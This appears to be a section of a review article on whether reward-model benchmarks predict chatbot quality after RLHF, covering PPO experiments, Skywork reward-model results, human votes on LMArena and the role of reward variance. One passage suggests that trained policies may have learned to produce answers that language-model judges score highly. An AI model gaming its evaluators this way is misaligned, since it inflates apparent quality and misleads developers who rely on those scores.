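### Reinforcement learning and the match between models

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the chatbot, called the policy, changes in response to the scores. It can drift towards answers unlike any in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. PPO training usually subtracts a penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point:

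reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy's probability for the answer and π₀ is that probability before training. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05, so an answer that has become 20 times as probable loses about 0.15 points.

The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training it with DPO on the same preference data that Malik and colleagues used for their reward models raised the average to 60.3. PPO reached about the same level with any suitably matched reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, and the best run did slightly better. A gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark therefore made little difference to the trained policy. Below that range, lower benchmark scores went with worse policies, so the benchmark can still help developers rule out poor reward models.

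Two kinds of mismatch made the results much worse. In the first, the reward model was trained only on Skywork 80K, but the PPO prompts came from the Tulu mixture. In the second, which hurt results more, the reward model's backbone was post-trained differently from the policy. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even though both were built from the same pretrained Llama. Lowering β to 0.0325 did not remove the gap.

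Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was therefore a poor choice of backbone for training Tulu, although it gave higher benchmark scores than Tulu's own 8-billion-parameter versions. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a leading reward model's recipe on their own chatbot's backbone instead of downloading the finished model. They could only test reward models that split text into tokens the same way Tulu does, so their experiment does not cover Qwen or Gemma.

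### Old and new Skywork models in training

The first version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper had no such test, as Wang complained in July 2025, but the later version includes one. Liu and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to two pretrained models, then trained each with four different reward models. The last two columns show average scores on four chat tests: MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard.

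| Reward model | RewardBench | Six-benchmark average | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 65.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 94.3 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.2 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.0 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The reward models finish in the same order with both policies. Their six-benchmark averages match that order, whereas RewardBench ranks the Gemma model above the smaller Qwen3 model. Training with the older Llama reward model left the Llama policy worse than fine-tuning alone did. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes that reward model as the most-downloaded of the five in its study. The new Llama reward model brought both policies slightly above the official chat versions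 from Meta and Alibaba, which average 40.2 and 51.2.

These results are the best evidence that the gains from the 26 million pairs come from more than fitting to benchmarks, but two features of the experiment favour the new models. First, the training prompts came from the same pool as the preference data, and Malik and colleagues had found that a reward model does better when the prompts resemble its training data. Second, the four chat tests use language models as judges, and language models also helped to label the new reward models' data, so the policies may have learned to produce answers that such judges score highly.

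The use of language-model judges may also explain why the choice of reward model mattered a lot here but little in Malik and colleagues' experiment. Their tests mostly have checkable answers, and a reward model that better predicts a judge's preferences may not help a chatbot solve more mathematics problems.

In the Skywork experiment, the Qwen policy did best with a Llama-based reward model, and the Llama policy did better with a Gemma-based reward model than with an older Llama-based one. Good data can evidently outweigh a difference in model family. But Liu and colleagues did not train a reward model from each policy's own fine-tuned version, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a matched one would have done.

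### People's votes on the finished chatbots

Using human judges avoids the circularity of testing with language models. PPE's developers at LMArena trained chatbots with different reward models and entered them on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compared two anonymous answers and voted for one. They then looked for the benchmark measurements that best predicted the votes. Liu and colleagues say that PPE scores correlated strongly with performance after RLHF. They also cite the PPE paper among several that found RewardBench scores correlated weakly, and in some cases negatively, with such performance.

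By that standard, the top of the 2024 leaderboard represents little progress. On PPE Preference, FsfairX agrees with 63.1% of votes, Skywork v0.2 with 62.2% (Llama) or 63.6% (Gemma), and INF-ORM with 64.2%. These models span 10 points on RewardBench but only 2 on PPE Preference. The newer Skywork Llama model reaches 77.3%. In their own test on an unpublished set of comparisons, Liu and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgements 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. They did not include the older Skywork models, so the test cannot show how much the new data added.

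### Accuracy and the spread of rewards

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that an accurate reward model can still be a slow teacher. Their argument concerns the size of the training signal. Leaving out the penalty, the direction in which reinforcement learning changes the policy for a prompt x is

g = E[(r(x, y) − m(x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

The average E is over the answers y that the policy generates, m(x) is their mean reward, and the last factor is the parameter change that would make an answer more likely. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, g is zero and the policy learns nothing. More generally, g can't be larger than the standard deviation of the rewards times a factor that depends only on the policy.

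Suppose two reward models put four answers in the same correct order. The first gives scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second gives 1.50, 1.51, 1.52 and 1.53. Both have perfect accuracy, but the standard deviations of their scores are 1.12 and 0.011, so the upper limit on the training signal is 100 times smaller for the second. With the penalty in place, differences of 0.01 would hardly move the policy.

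In this example, multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would solve the problem. Rescaling is less useful if a reward model separates good answers from bad ones on a benchmark, where the answers come from many chatbots, but gives nearly equal scores to everything one particular policy writes. The spread of its scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can train one chatbot well and another poorly. This could partly explain why the mismatched reward models failed to improve Tulu.

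A large spread is not enough either, since random scores also vary widely but give no useful guidance in training. Malik and colleagues cite the work as evidence that both accuracy and variance affect the outcome of RLHF. Most benchmarks measure only accuracy. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 also considers the gaps between scores, but only for a fixed set of answers. To measure the spread that matters in training, a developer has to sample several answers per prompt from the chatbot being trained and score them.
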